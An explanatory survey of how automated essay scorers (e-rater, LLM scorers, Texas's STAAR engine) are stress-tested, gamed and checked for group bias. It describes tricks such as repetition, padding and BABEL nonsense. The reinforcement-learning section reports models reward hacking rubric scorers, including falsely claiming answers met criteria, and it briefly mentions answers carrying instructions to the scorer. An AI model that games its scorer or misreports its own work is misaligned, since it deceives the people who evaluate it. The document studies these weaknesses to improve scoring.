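Before ETS used e-rater on the GRE, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001), in *Stumping E-Rater*, asked writing experts and others to trick it. Wendler and Bridgeman (2014) include the researchers' own summary in *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test*. The 27 writers included students, linguistics professors and ETS assessment specialists. They received a description of e-rater's techniques and the cue words it looked for. The researchers asked them to write two essays for each of two GRE questions, one that e-rater would mark too high and one that it would mark too low. Two trained readers then marked the 63 essays without knowing what each writer had been trying to do.

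| | Two readers | E-rater and a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Same mark | 52% | 34% |
| Within one point | 92% | 65% |
| Correlation | 0.82 | 0.42 and 0.37 |

In the same team's study of course papers and grades, e-rater's marks on ordinary GRE essays were within one point of the readers' marks 93% of the time. That fell to 65% when skilled writers composed essays to make the program and the readers disagree. The lower figure therefore does not estimate e-rater's accuracy on a real test.

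The writers who tried to trick e-rater found it easier to raise its marks than to lower them. E-rater gave 26 of the 30 essays that were supposed to score too high a better mark than the readers did, but it underrated only 10 of the 24 that were supposed to score too low. Some of the 26 may have scored too high without any trick, because the e-rater of the time tended to avoid extreme marks and would probably have marked any bad essay higher than the readers did. That tendency can't explain the essays that e-rater gave a 6, the top mark.

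The largest gaps came from essays that repeated the same paragraphs several times. Some writers pasted exact copies, while others reworded the first sentence, replaced a few key words and reordered the rest. NCTE (2013), the American association of English teachers, adds in a summary of the study that other essays that scored 6 used key phrases from the question but agreed with it instead of analysing it. The underrated essays included some with subtle transitions between ideas or frequent literary allusions.

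ETS later added filters to e-rater. Some flag essays that share very little vocabulary with the question, and others flag essays that keep repeating the same content words. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014), in a summary of *Stumping e-rater*, report that essays with this kind of repetition now go directly to human raters and get no e-rater score. ETS calls these flags advisories. An advisory marks a response as unusual and its machine score as possibly untrustworthy, but it doesn't change how e-rater scores unflagged responses.

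### The BABEL generator

Defenders of automated scoring maintained that experts could fool a program but students could not. Perelman tested this claim using a program that understood less than any student. In 2014, he and three undergraduates built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language (BABEL) Generator, which turns one to three keywords into an essay of complete nonsense, with sentences such as "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) says that they needed only four weekly meetings and based the design largely on ETS's published description of e-rater V.2. The essays got high scores from all four scoring programs that the team could access.

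Perelman submitted BABEL essays to Score It Now, a practice website where e-rater marked GRE essays from 1 to 6. Of the 38 essays that received a valid score, 16 got a 6, and 14 of those had between 950 and 999 words. The site's feedback on top-scoring essays included the comment that the writer "articulates a clear and insightful position". Perelman's web page *BABEL Generator* lists every score with its word count, which allows a comparison by length:

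| Length in words | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 600 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4.2 |
| 600–949 | 12 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 5.2 |
| 950–999 | 21 | 0 | 7 | 14 | 5.7 |

Because all the essays were equally meaningless, comparing their scores by length is close to an experiment on padding. Perelman made the longer essays by mixing paragraphs from two that BABEL had generated from the same keywords. The longest group scored about 1.5 points higher than the shortest, although five short essays are too few to measure the effect precisely. Length does not fully explain the scores, since even 500-word essays usually got a 4. Another essay, with 1,071 words, got a 0 and a warning that it was too long to score accurately.

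A program that gives a 6 to an essay without an argument doesn't require an argument for a 6, which is strong evidence of construct underrepresentation. But such a score doesn't show that any student got an undeserved 6 on the real GRE, where a person also reads every essay.

### A flag for nonsense

In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) describe ETS's response. They generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays for 100 questions from five writing tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of the essays a 4 or 5, and its advisories caught none of them. On three of the tasks, a 2016 version with new features for coherence and grammaticality gave more of the essays a 3. The researchers acknowledged that the scores were still much higher than the essays deserved.

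To build the new flag, they also collected about 97,000 essays that test takers had written in good faith and that had similar e-rater scores. They used four fifths of all the essays to train a random forest, a set of decision trees that each classify an essay and then vote. Each tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, in this case about the values of e-rater's own features, such as error rates and word length. The random forest classified all of the remaining 41,260 essays correctly.

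Such accuracy is less impressive because the two kinds of essay were very different. Cahill and colleagues compared them on each feature with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap, at any cut-off, between the shares of the two groups that fall below it. A value of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means a single cut-off separates the groups completely. For the rarity of the vocabulary, the statistic was 1.00 on all five tasks, so a simple limit on rare words would have caught practically every BABEL essay. For e-rater's development feature, the values were lower, ranging from 0.26 to 0.77.

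The researchers then ran the flag on 434,656 essays from real tests. It flagged 90, or about one in 4,800. The figure of 76 in their abstract covers only one of the five tasks. Human raters had given 58 of the 90 a 0 or judged them unscorable, given 31 a 1, and given one a 2. The flag would therefore hardly ever affect a competent writer, and on a high-stakes test a flagged essay would go to another person. But this trial couldn't show how well the flag catches cheating, because nobody had identified which writers, if any, were trying to game the scorer.

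### Does the flag answer Perelman's criticism?

Perelman replied that the flag solves a problem that doesn't exist, since no student can run BABEL during an exam. But students can inflate their essays and memorise long, rare words, and he argued that test preparation companies already teach them to exploit such weaknesses. He also pointed out that the 2016 version still gave 5s to about three quarters of the BABEL essays on one task and to nearly all of them on another.

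An automated scorer can flag extreme values of a proxy and still reward students for inflating it. Suppose a scorer adds 0.1 points for each rare word per 100 words and flags any essay with more than 20 per 100. A student who goes from 5 rare words per 100 to 15 gains a full point without triggering the flag, which only limits how far she can take the strategy.

It is less clear than Perelman suggests whether e-rater rewards students for this in practice. When ETS researchers replaced 5% of the words in real essays with longer, rarer ones, most scores stayed the same. Perelman objects that 5% is only 10 words in a 200-word essay. The evidence therefore leaves a wide gap between essays with a few odd words and essays that are complete nonsense. Cahill and colleagues accept that essays that mix nonsense with reasonable text may be harder to detect, but they doubt that such essays would fool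 the scorer as successfully. A researcher could test this by replacing 10%, 20% and 40% of the sentences in real essays with BABEL sentences, then checking whether any of these changes raises the score without triggering the flag.

Cahill and colleagues showed that ETS can stop BABEL essays from keeping their scores with almost no effect on honest writers. Perelman is right that this doesn't make the scores of other essays depend on meaning. But the BABEL evidence alone doesn't support his demand that ETS immediately stop using e-rater for TOEFL and for its test for future teachers. Cahill and colleagues explain that on high-stakes tests such as TOEFL, ETS sends an essay to expert raters if e-rater scores it far above the human rating, and typically discards the e-rater score.

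The same paper also tested a measure closer to the missing skill. A language-processing program represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for related words, and the researchers averaged the similarity of all pairs of content words in an essay. Average values across the five tasks ranged from 0.103 to 0.135 for real essays and from 0.092 to 0.096 for BABEL essays. The measure separated the two kinds almost completely on four tasks, but they overlapped considerably on the fifth, in which test takers compare two sources. The measure ignores word order, so shuffling the words of a good essay would leave the measure's value unchanged.

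### Memorised phrases

Real test takers can memorise stock phrases, known as shell language. This strategy predates the use of e-rater on the GRE. Perelman cites a 1983 account of a placement test at Brooklyn College, where readers found a batch of papers that used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order in paragraph after paragraph.

Human raters can notice memorised text that a program might miss. Perelman quotes ETS researchers who suggested that coaching schools in mainland China have students memorise long passages. A human rater who notices that such a passage is slightly off topic may give it a low mark, while e-rater would reward its correct grammar and clear structure. TOEFL Resources' test-preparation blog post *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four* quotes an ETS report on the signs of memorisation that raters noticed in GRE essays. These included generic statements,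 paragraphs that all began with the same sentence pattern, and a loss of cohesion after the first few memorised sentences.

Bejar and colleagues investigated whether shell language had affected actual GRE scores. They ran their detection software on more than 200,000 essays, and its results agreed well with the judgements of two scoring experts. They then used it to select essays for rescoring and found no evidence that shell language had influenced the original scores. The new scores were lower than the originals, but they interpreted this as general leniency in the original scoring.

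This is reassuring about a test in which people read every essay. It is weaker evidence about a program that scores alone, because the human readers, rather than the program, may have recognised the shell. A developer could test such a program by deleting the stock phrases from real essays and scoring them again.

### AI-written essays

LLMs can now supply grammatical, well-organised text of any length, whatever the quality of its argument. Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, had ten LLMs from 2023 and 2024 write 100 essays of about 500 words on each of two GRE questions. Experienced GRE raters marked all 2,000 without knowing that some of the essays came from AI, and e-rater marked them too. E-rater's average was higher than the human average for every LLM. These are five of the ten:

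| LLM | Human average | E-rater average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.79 |
| Llama 1 13B | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 |

Nobody had asked the LLMs to trick e-rater. Zhong and colleagues attribute the differences in scores to almost faultless language combined with shallow meaning. Human writers rarely combine the two, because people who make few language errors also tend to argue better. E-rater's weights rely on that link, which is weaker in AI-written text. This is clearest for the oldest model in the table. The raters gave 78% of its essays a 2 or less, while e-rater gave about the same share a 4 or more.

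LLMs have improved greatly since then, and the difference may be smaller for essays whose arguments deserve a high mark. But closer agreement between the raters and the program would not make the score valid. If the test is meant to measure a student's own writing, an essay that an LLM wrote for the student provides no evidence of that skill. The testing organisation has to find out who wrote the essay, which is a separate task from scoring it.

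### Empty, shuffled and off-topic answers

LLM scorers can compare an answer with its question, so they should be less likely to give credit for irrelevant text. Deng and colleagues replaced students' science answers with fixed texts such as "Solution" or "I don't know", and the LLM rejected more than 90% of these replacements. The remaining few per cent could still matter, because if a scorer accepts 5% of such answers, a student who writes "Solution" for 20 questions can expect credit for one.

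Automated scorers have more difficulty with plausible but irrelevant answers. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025) reports on systems, many of them built on LLMs, that rated answers to questions about a text. When the organisers gave them answers that were closely related to the text but not to the question, most of the systems lowered their ratings, but nowhere near to zero. The same happened when the organisers shuffled the words of the answers. Walsh and Ivan's scorer gave scores closer to the bottom of its scale when they paired answers with a question about a different skill.

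A response to an LLM scorer can also contain instructions addressed to the scorer, which developers have to test for separately.

### Training a model against a scorer

Researchers can also use reinforcement learning to automate the search for answers that earn undeserved scores. A model writes several answers to a question, a scorer marks them, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. After many rounds, the model tends to produce whatever the scorer rewards, even if nobody predicted what that would be. AI developers use this method to improve chatbots on open-ended tasks, with an LLM scoring each answer against a rubric. The answers are mostly medical or scientific advice rather than student essays, but the scorer works much like a prompted essay scorer.

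In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small LLM by reinforcement learning, with GPT-4o-mini scoring its answers against rubrics. At regular intervals, three stronger LLMs checked the rubric criteria for which the model had just started to get credit. The share of this new credit that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions, while the scores GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising. With a more accurate scorer, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

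The scorer made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. It accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for something the answer only implied, or accepted a related idea in place of the right one. An essay scorer could make the same mistakes, for example by crediting Ben with answering the main objection because he mentioned that some people disagree.

A more accurate scorer did not solve the whole problem. When the three strong LLMs used the rubric, they preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of the questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Listing what a good answer contains is easier than listing all the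 ways an answer can go wrong, so such a rubric underrepresents the construct even if the scorer applies it perfectly. However, the judges were all LLMs and may share preferences that people don't have.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal and looked for its cause. Training a model on medical questions raised its score on the usual kind of rubric from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on doctor-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in verbose text.

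The trained model's answers were four times as long as before, but length was not the main cause, since cutting them by 42% left the score on the doctors' criteria unchanged. The problem was that the rubric added up points, so the model could make up for a missed decision with easier items. When the researchers grouped the same criteria and gave credit only if every criterion in a group was met, the model recovered a third of the loss. An essay rubric that adds up points has the same weakness, because a student who never answers the objection can make up for it with a neat introduction, a conclusion and plenty of transitions.

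The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to imitate what trained models do. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. The researchers could measure the weakness this way without training a model, but they knew which edits to try because they had seen what the trained models did.

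Training against a scorer doesn't always make answers worse. On writing tasks in the same study, two LLM judges without a rubric preferred the trained model almost every time. This may mean that the writing improved, or that the judges rewarded the same superficial qualities as the scorer. Answers also don't always get steadily longer. In an experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), length went up and down during training, although scores on questions outside the training set fell from a peak of 0.795 to 0.629.

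Some of the tricks that models learn in training resemble those of the writers who challenged e-rater. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model trained to write critiques learned to repeat identical ones, and the researchers had to instruct the scorer to check for repetition. Other tricks are new. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly claimed its answers met the rubric, even when the required explanation was missing, and the scorer could reward these claims with high marks. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a story-writing model repeated more phrases after training and inserted stray non-English text.

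*CARE* (2026) recommends updating the rubric during training as new tricks appear. ETS has updated its advisories in much the same way. Both approaches are limited because someone has to notice a trick before they can write a rule against it.

A model trained to raise its scores from an automated scorer may find tricks that no student would, because a student can't submit thousands of essays to a live test. But a practice site that returns a score after every attempt makes a slower search possible, and a coaching company could teach the results to its customers. The scorer's developer can search first by training such a model and having people read the answers whose scores rose most. The developer can then test each trick with a controlled edit to real students' answers.

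## Evidence from comparing groups of test takers

Groups of test takers often write differently because of their schooling, language or coaching. If one group writes longer essays than another group of equal skill, a scorer that rewards length will raise the first group's marks above the human ratings. A developer can see this by comparing the groups, without making controlled edits to the essays.

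The invented scorer for the argument test gave length a weight of 0.22, even though its raters ignored length. Suppose students from one country write essays one standard deviation longer than equally skilled students from elsewhere. Ideal raters would give both groups the same average score, but the scorer would give the first group 0.22 points more. If both groups wrote equally long essays, the difference would disappear, but the scorer would still reward padding. A group difference can therefore reveal that a scorer relies on a proxy, but finding no difference doesn't rule this out.

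Madnani and Cahill (2018), in *Automated Scoring*, cite the rule in the 2014 *Standards* that developers should report evidence of validity for relevant groups of test takers. They add that researchers in language processing seldom discuss bias in scores, partly because public essay collections lack demographic data.

### Average differences and differences at equal skill

The usual measure is the standardised mean difference between machine marks and human ratings, calculated separately for each group. ETS applies a limit of 0.10 to groups, stricter than the 0.15 limit for all test takers together. A second measure compares the marks that different groups receive for essays showing equal skill, normally using the human rating as a proxy for skill.

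The two measures can disagree. In this invented example, each group has 100 essays, human ratings are either 2 or 4, and the ratings reflect skill exactly.

| Group | Essays rated 2 and 4 | Machine marks for a 2 and a 4 | Average human rating | Average machine mark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 and 20 | 2.30 and 3.70 | 2.40 | 2.58 | +0.18 |
| B | 20 and 80 | 2.30 and 3.70 | 3.60 | 3.42 | −0.18 |
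| C | 80 and 20 | 2.12 and 3.52 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 0.00 |

The ratings have a standard deviation of about 1, so the differences for groups A and B both exceed the limit of 0.10. Yet the machine gives equally good essays from A and B the same marks. It pulls all marks towards the middle, which raises the average of a group with many weak essays and lowers that of a group with many strong ones. Group C is within the limit, with a difference of zero, although its students get 0.18 points less than equally skilled students in the other groups.

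Correcting one problem can expose the other. If the developer stretched the machine's scale so that A and B matched their human ratings exactly, C's average would fall 0.26 points below its human average. Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019) similarly concluded in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications* that different definitions of fairness may require different solutions, and that a scorer may not be able to satisfy all of them.

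Developers can calculate such measures with RSMTool, an open-source program from ETS for evaluating scorers. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) describes three standard ones. Each is the share of the variation in the machine's errors that group membership explains. Overall score accuracy uses squared errors, so it shows whether the machine is less accurate for some groups. Overall score difference uses signed errors, so it shows whether the machine favours some groups. Conditional score difference also uses signed errors but holds the human rating constant. For groups A and B alone, the values would be 0%, 36% and 0%.

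Random error in the human ratings distorts this last measure, as it did the partial correlation with length. Suppose two groups' true ratings differ by one point on average, and the human ratings have a reliability of 0.70 within each group. Among essays with the same human rating, a machine that gave every essay its true rating would score the stronger group's essays an average of 0.3 points higher ((1 − 0.70) × 1) and so appear biased.

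### When the raters are biased

Both measures use the human rating as the correct score, so they reflect the machine's error minus the raters' error. If raters mark a group 0.3 points too low and the machine marks it correctly, the difference is +0.3, the same as if the raters were right and the machine marked the group 0.3 points too high. If the machine has learned the raters' bias, the difference is zero, but the students still lose 0.3 points.

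Raters can form an impression of a writer without knowing who wrote the essay. Kelly-Riley (2024) found that raters of writing portfolios at an American university included perceived demographic characteristics in their idea of good writing. A developer who suspects such a bias can check whether machine scores and human ratings predict an outside measure, such as grades, equally well in each group. ETS includes this check in its evaluations. Grades may also be biased, however.

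### E-rater and essays from mainland China

Before using e-rater on the GRE, ETS tested it on more than 750,000 essays from 2006 and 2007. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues report the results in the collection edited by Wendler and Bridgeman. On the issue task, in which test takers argue for a position on a general claim, e-rater's overall average score differed from the human raters' by only 0.01 standard deviations. For test takers in mainland China, however, e-rater's scores were as much as 0.60 standard deviations higher than the human scores. On the argument task, in which test takers evaluate someone else's reasoning, e-rater's scores for African American test takers were as much as 0.18 standard deviations lower than the human scores. The researchers found no other substantial differences.

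Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, report that e-rater scored some groups higher than human raters did and others lower. E-rater gave issue essays from mainland China an average of 3.74 points, and human raters gave them 3.29. On the argument task, African American test takers averaged 3.1 from e-rater and 3.3 from human raters.

Ramineni, Williamson and Weng then examined essays from 2009 and 2010. These are some of their results for the issue task:

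| Group | Essays | Human average | E-rater average | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 | 0.68 |
| India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 | 0.09 |
| Korea | 1,008 | 2.81 | 2.84 | 0.02 |
| Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.06 |
| White | 56,058 | 4.00 | 3.97 | −0.04 |
| African American | 6,263 | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.09 |

The value of 0.68 is somewhat inflated because the difference was divided by the spread of marks within the Chinese group, which is narrow. Dividing it by the spread of ratings across all the groups in the study, roughly 0.86 points, would give 0.52, which is still five times the limit. The difference barely affects the overall average because only about 4% of the essays came from mainland China.

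A tendency to pull marks towards the middle is unlikely to explain the differences in the table. Such a tendency would raise the low marks that human raters gave Chinese test takers, as it did for group A. But the raters gave similarly low marks to test takers in India, Korea and Taiwan, and e-rater hardly raised those. Pulling marks towards the middle would also have raised the African American average, which was slightly below the overall average, but e-rater lowered it.

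### Memorised text or length?

Bridgeman and colleagues argued that the gap between e-rater and human scores probably had a cultural cause, since Taiwan and mainland China share a language. They suspected that some test takers used memorised passages from coaching schools, which raters would mark down as off topic but e-rater would not. The gap was smaller on the argument task, where a prepared passage is harder to fit in, and they took this as support for this explanation.

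This evidence is indirect. Test takers in Taiwan and on the mainland may differ in more than memorisation, for example in essay length. E-rater also used separate models for the two tasks, so a smaller difference on the argument task could reflect different weights. Bejar and colleagues rescored GRE essays with shell language, but this doesn't resolve the question, because they tested whether stock phrases had influenced the original scores, not whether they explain why e-rater and human raters disagreed about this group.

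Ramineni, Williamson and Weng compared e-rater's feature values for test takers in China with those for all test takers. On the issue task, test takers in China wrote longer essays with more sophisticated vocabulary and a higher value for organisation, a feature that counts discourse units. They also made more errors in grammar, usage and mechanics. E-rater adds up such strengths and weaknesses, so length can make up for errors.

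The researchers then had five experts re-mark essays on which e-rater and the original rater had disagreed most. These were 90 issue essays from China and 313 argument essays by test takers from China and Taiwan and by African American test takers. They concluded that e-rater penalized language errors too lightly, gave too much credit for length and occasionally gave too little for content. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, add that raters seemed to follow conditional rules instead of adding up features.

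An invented example shows how this could separate the two. Suppose a program calculates

mark = 3.5 + 0.5 × length + 0.2 × vocabulary − 0.4 × errors

with each feature in standard deviations from the average. An essay that is one standard deviation above average on all three gets 3.8. A rater who never gives more than 3 to an essay with that many errors gives it a 3. In most groups, long essays contain relatively few errors, so the rule rarely matters and the program agrees well with the rater. In a group that often combines length with errors, the program will be too generous again and again.

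The expert review supports this account more directly than the comparison with Taiwan supports memorisation, but it has two weaknesses. Most essays had only one human rating, so a sample of the largest disagreements will include many essays that the rater misjudged. The experts also did not re-mark equally extreme cases from groups whose human and e-rater scores did not differ overall. Re-marking such essays from India, for example, would help show whether e-rater overrates long, error-filled essays in general or whether something else about the Chinese essays is involved.

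The two explanations are also compatible, because a memorised passage adds length, structure and rare words even if the sentences around it contain errors. According to a passage quoted by TOEFL Resources, raters found that shell text and wording copied from the question were "prevalent" in the Chinese essays.

Another possibility is that the raters were too harsh. Language errors could have caused the same halo effect in GRE raters as misspellings did in trainee teachers. E-rater would then look lenient because it penalized each error only once. Ramineni and Williamson left open whether the differences come from faults in e-rater, human scoring or both.

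The results for African American test takers remain harder to explain. The experts commented that e-rater sometimes undervalues content, which could explain the results if the ideas in this group's essays are better than the surface features. This is only a guess until someone measures the quality of the ideas separately.

Because of these group differences, ETS decided to use e-rater only to check human ratings on the GRE. An essay would get a second human rating if the e-rater and human scores differed by more than half a point, which the researchers expected for about 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays. With this rule, they found no group differences of concern in the final scores, although e-rater's error remained.

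### LLM scorers and unlabelled essays

The Hechinger Report, an education news site, describes how ETS had GPT-4o mark argumentative essays that American students had written between 2015 and 2019. GPT-4o marked them almost a point lower than human raters did on a six-point scale, and the penalty was larger for Asian American students. Neither GPT-4o nor the raters had information about the students' ethnicity, so the additional penalty must have come from something in the essays, though not necessarily a proxy for ethnicity. If Asian American students had higher human ratings than other students, a scorer that compresses the scale would lower their scores more, as it did for group B.

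*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* makes a much more detailed comparison, using 12,100 TOEFL essays, 1,100 by native speakers of each of 11 languages. The scorer was a version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, fine-tuned on 480 other essays. For each essay, the study had only the band that ETS raters had assigned (low, medium or high), so it compared the model's marks within each band. The last column of the table shows how far the marks for speakers of each language were above or below the average for their band, in standard deviations.

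| First language | Essays rated high | Offset within band |
|---|---|---|
| German | 61% | +0.55 |
| French | 42% | +0.32 |
| Hindi | 58% | +0.29 |
| Spanish | 42% | +0.11 |
| Turkish | 36% | −0.01 |
| Italian | 28% | −0.01 |
| Telugu | 32% | −0.10 |
| Chinese | 25% | −0.23 |
| Arabic | 18% | −0.24 |
| Japanese | 17% | −0.34 |
| Korean | 23% | −0.34 |

The order of the languages was almost the same in all three bands. In the medium band, speakers of the four European languages (German, French, Italian and Spanish) scored 0.33 points higher than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Uneven training data did not explain these differences, since Korean and Spanish speakers had written similar numbers of the training essays (56 and 52) but their offsets had opposite signs.

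Among Japanese speakers, the model moved 91 of the 188 high essays down a band and 84 of the 233 low essays up a band. This helped weak writers and hurt strong ones, but an average for the whole group would not have shown it. Whichever way the model's 55 errors on medium essays went, the group's average band stayed within 0.06 of the raters' average.

The study gives two possible explanations for the offsets. The model may respond to features of the writing that go with a first language but lie outside the construct, or the bands may be too coarse to show real differences in quality. The table gives some support to the second explanation. The offsets have a correlation of 0.94 with the share of essays rated high, and they fit a division between Europe and East Asia less well, since Hindi speakers gained and Italian speakers did not. In a strong group, more of the medium essays will be near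 the top of the band, and an accurate scorer should mark them higher.

By a rough calculation, this could explain about half of the 0.33-point difference that the study found. If the ratings in each region follow a normal distribution with the published shares in each band, the average medium essay would deserve a score of 3.12 in the European groups and 3.03 in the East Asian ones. Random error in the ratings widens this difference to 0.17 points if we assume a reliability of 0.80. The rest of the 0.33 points could come from a proxy, or from real skill that the raters missed.

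The same paper reports an earlier result that is harder to explain by coarse bands. Liu, Qi and Lu (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and tested it on 880 TOEFL essays, 220 each by speakers of Chinese, French, German and Spanish. The model was more lenient than the raters towards all four groups, and most lenient towards German speakers, with a standardised difference of 0.29. That difference is an average for the whole group, so the position of essays within a band matters much less. Pulling marks towards the middle would have lowered the German average, because so many of those essays were strong. However, the essays came from the same collection as those in the Gemma study, so if the ETS raters were slightly harsh on German speakers, both models would appear to favour them.

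The Gemma study suggests that a developer could correct the offset by calibration if it proved to be bias. Adding points for Japanese speakers and deducting them for German speakers would align the averages, but two identical essays would then get different marks because of their writers' first languages. Finding the feature responsible and reducing its influence on everyone's score would be better.

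### Finding the feature behind a difference

Many combinations of features can produce the same group difference. Suppose one group's essays are half a standard deviation longer than average and their vocabulary is half a standard deviation rarer. A scorer with a weight of 0.4 on length and none on vocabulary raises the group's marks by 0.2. So does a scorer with those weights reversed. Comparing the group's marks with human ratings would give the same result for both scorers, but the developers would have to fix different things.

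With a regression scorer, the developer can break down the machine's side of the difference, as after a controlled edit, by multiplying each feature's weight by the group's difference on that feature. The human side can't be broken down this way because it has no list of weights. If raters mark a group down for empty content and the scorer has no content feature, the difference comes from that missing feature, and the developer can't find it by examining the weights.

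With an LLM scorer, the developer has to change the text. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the writing style in mathematics, programming and essay tasks, told the LLM nothing about the student's background, and measured whether the style distorted the scores. For the TOEFL essays, a developer could correct only the article errors in essays by Japanese speakers, or add the same kind of error to essays by German speakers, and have the model mark both versions. If the marks moved by much more than trained raters thought the errors deserved, the developer would have found one cause of the offset.

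Researchers could separate the explanations for the Chinese GRE essays in a similar way. ETS has software that finds passages closely resembling other test takers' text. Researchers could use it to pick out essays with and without memorised passages, from China and elsewhere, and match them on length, vocabulary and error rates. If e-rater overrated only the essays with memorised passages, Bridgeman and colleagues' suspicion would be right. If it overrated all long essays with many errors, wherever they came from, the problem would be e-rater's weights, and developers would need to change them even for groups that show no difference.

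## Evidence from scorers in public use

The GRE used e-rater only to check human raters' scores. In Texas, a scoring program has given most of the final marks for written answers on the state's school tests, called STAAR, since December 2023, usually with no person reading the answer. The test results affect which students have to take remedial classes and the A-to-F grade the state gives each school. The state has published a detailed technical report on the program, and school districts have contested tens of thousands of marks.

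### How Texas scores an essay

Texas's automated scoring engine learns to predict human marks. The Texas Tribune (2024) reports that the state first collected 3,000 answers that had gone through two rounds of human scoring. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, human raters then marked a random sample of new answers during the live test. The contractor, Cambium Assessment, retrained the engine on some of these and had it score every answer again. All students therefore got marks from the same final version, fitted to that year's writing and raters. However, the retraining data were mainly answers on which two raters had agreed, so the engine learned mostly from clear cases.

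For each essay, the engine predicts one mark for ideas (0 to 6) and one for conventions (0 to 4), each the sum of two raters' scores. Its features cover grammar, spelling, text complexity, paragraphing, sentence variety and the answer's meaning. The technical report lists features for the engine as a whole, without assigning them to either mark. Readers therefore can't tell whether a misspelling such as "experince" can also lower the ideas mark, for which the rubric doesn't count misspellings.

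Fixed rules come before any prediction. They give a zero to an essay of eight words or fewer, for example, or one with 80% of its text copied from the passage or the question. The engine then sends some of the other essays to people, whose marks replace its own:

| Treatment in spring 2024 | Share of 3.2 million essays | Source of the final mark |
|---|---|---|
| Zero under a fixed rule | 10.0% | Rule |
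| Random selection | 9.0% | People |
| Unusual vocabulary or unusual marks | 3.7% | People |
| Low estimated chance of matching a human mark | 16.5% | People |
| All other essays | 60.8% | Engine |

The length rule is easy to defend, since a student can hardly develop an idea in eight words. But it gave zeros to 9.6% of third-grade essays. The random selection for human marking leaves out every essay that gets a zero this way, so the human marks can't be used to check these rules.

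According to Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, the state estimates that scoring everything by hand would take four to five times as many people and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year.

### What the published checks cover

The randomly selected essays provide the best evidence, because raters mark them without seeing the engine's marks. In spring 2024, agreement (QWK) between the engine and the raters ranged from 0.86 to 0.92 for ideas and from 0.81 to 0.88 for conventions. Their average marks differed by less than 0.15 standard deviations in every grade. A minority of these essays had also been used to train the engine.

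The Texas Education Agency also compared marks by sex, ethnicity, family income and whether students were still learning English. All the essay questions met its limits in every group, but the state used the general limit of 0.15 standard deviations, and some results would fail ETS's limit of 0.10. For example, the engine marked White third-graders' conventions 0.15 standard deviations lower than the raters did. A scorer that pulls marks towards the middle could produce such a difference in a group with high marks.

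The same sample is also relevant to an early complaint about zeros. Texas AFT, a teachers' union, pointed out that about 8 in 10 written answers on the English II test got a zero in the engine's first round, compared with about a quarter the previous spring, when people scored everything. The state replied that many students in the autumn round were retaking a test they had failed. That is plausible, and because the two rounds had different students, we can't tell from them how much the engine contributed to the increase. An earlier autumn round would be a better comparison, but the state had also redesigned the essay questions and their rubrics, according to slides from the Texas Education Agency.

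In spring 2024, by contrast, human raters and the engine scored the same essays. The engine gave fewer zeros for ideas than the raters did in all eight grades. In fifth grade, it gave zeros to 38% of the essays, while the raters gave zeros to 47%. This is good evidence against the claim that the trained models give too many zeros, at least in that round. The comparison doesn't cover zeros that come from fixed rules.

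None of the tables in the technical report breaks the results down by length or number of misspellings. The high agreement could therefore come partly from the scorer relying on proxies such as these, including any that the raters also favour.

### What rescoring requests can show

A district or a parent can ask for a person to rescore an answer. Menchaca gives the number of requests for the reading tests, and News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports the 2025 results, though some reviews were still under way.

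| Spring | Requests | Scores raised | Share raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | – | – |
| 2025 | 21,620 | nearly 6,200 | 28% |
| 2026 | 64,489 | more than 13,300 | 21% |

The counts may not all use the same unit or period. Dallas alone reported sending in more than 4,600 answers in 2024, more than the total for the whole state.

The scoring engine had first graded 58% of the scores that went up in 2026, and people had graded the other 42%. In spring 2024, the engine supplied 71.8% of the final scores on these tests. If that share was similar in 2026, an engine score was about half as likely to go up as a human score (58/71.8 compared with 42/28.2).

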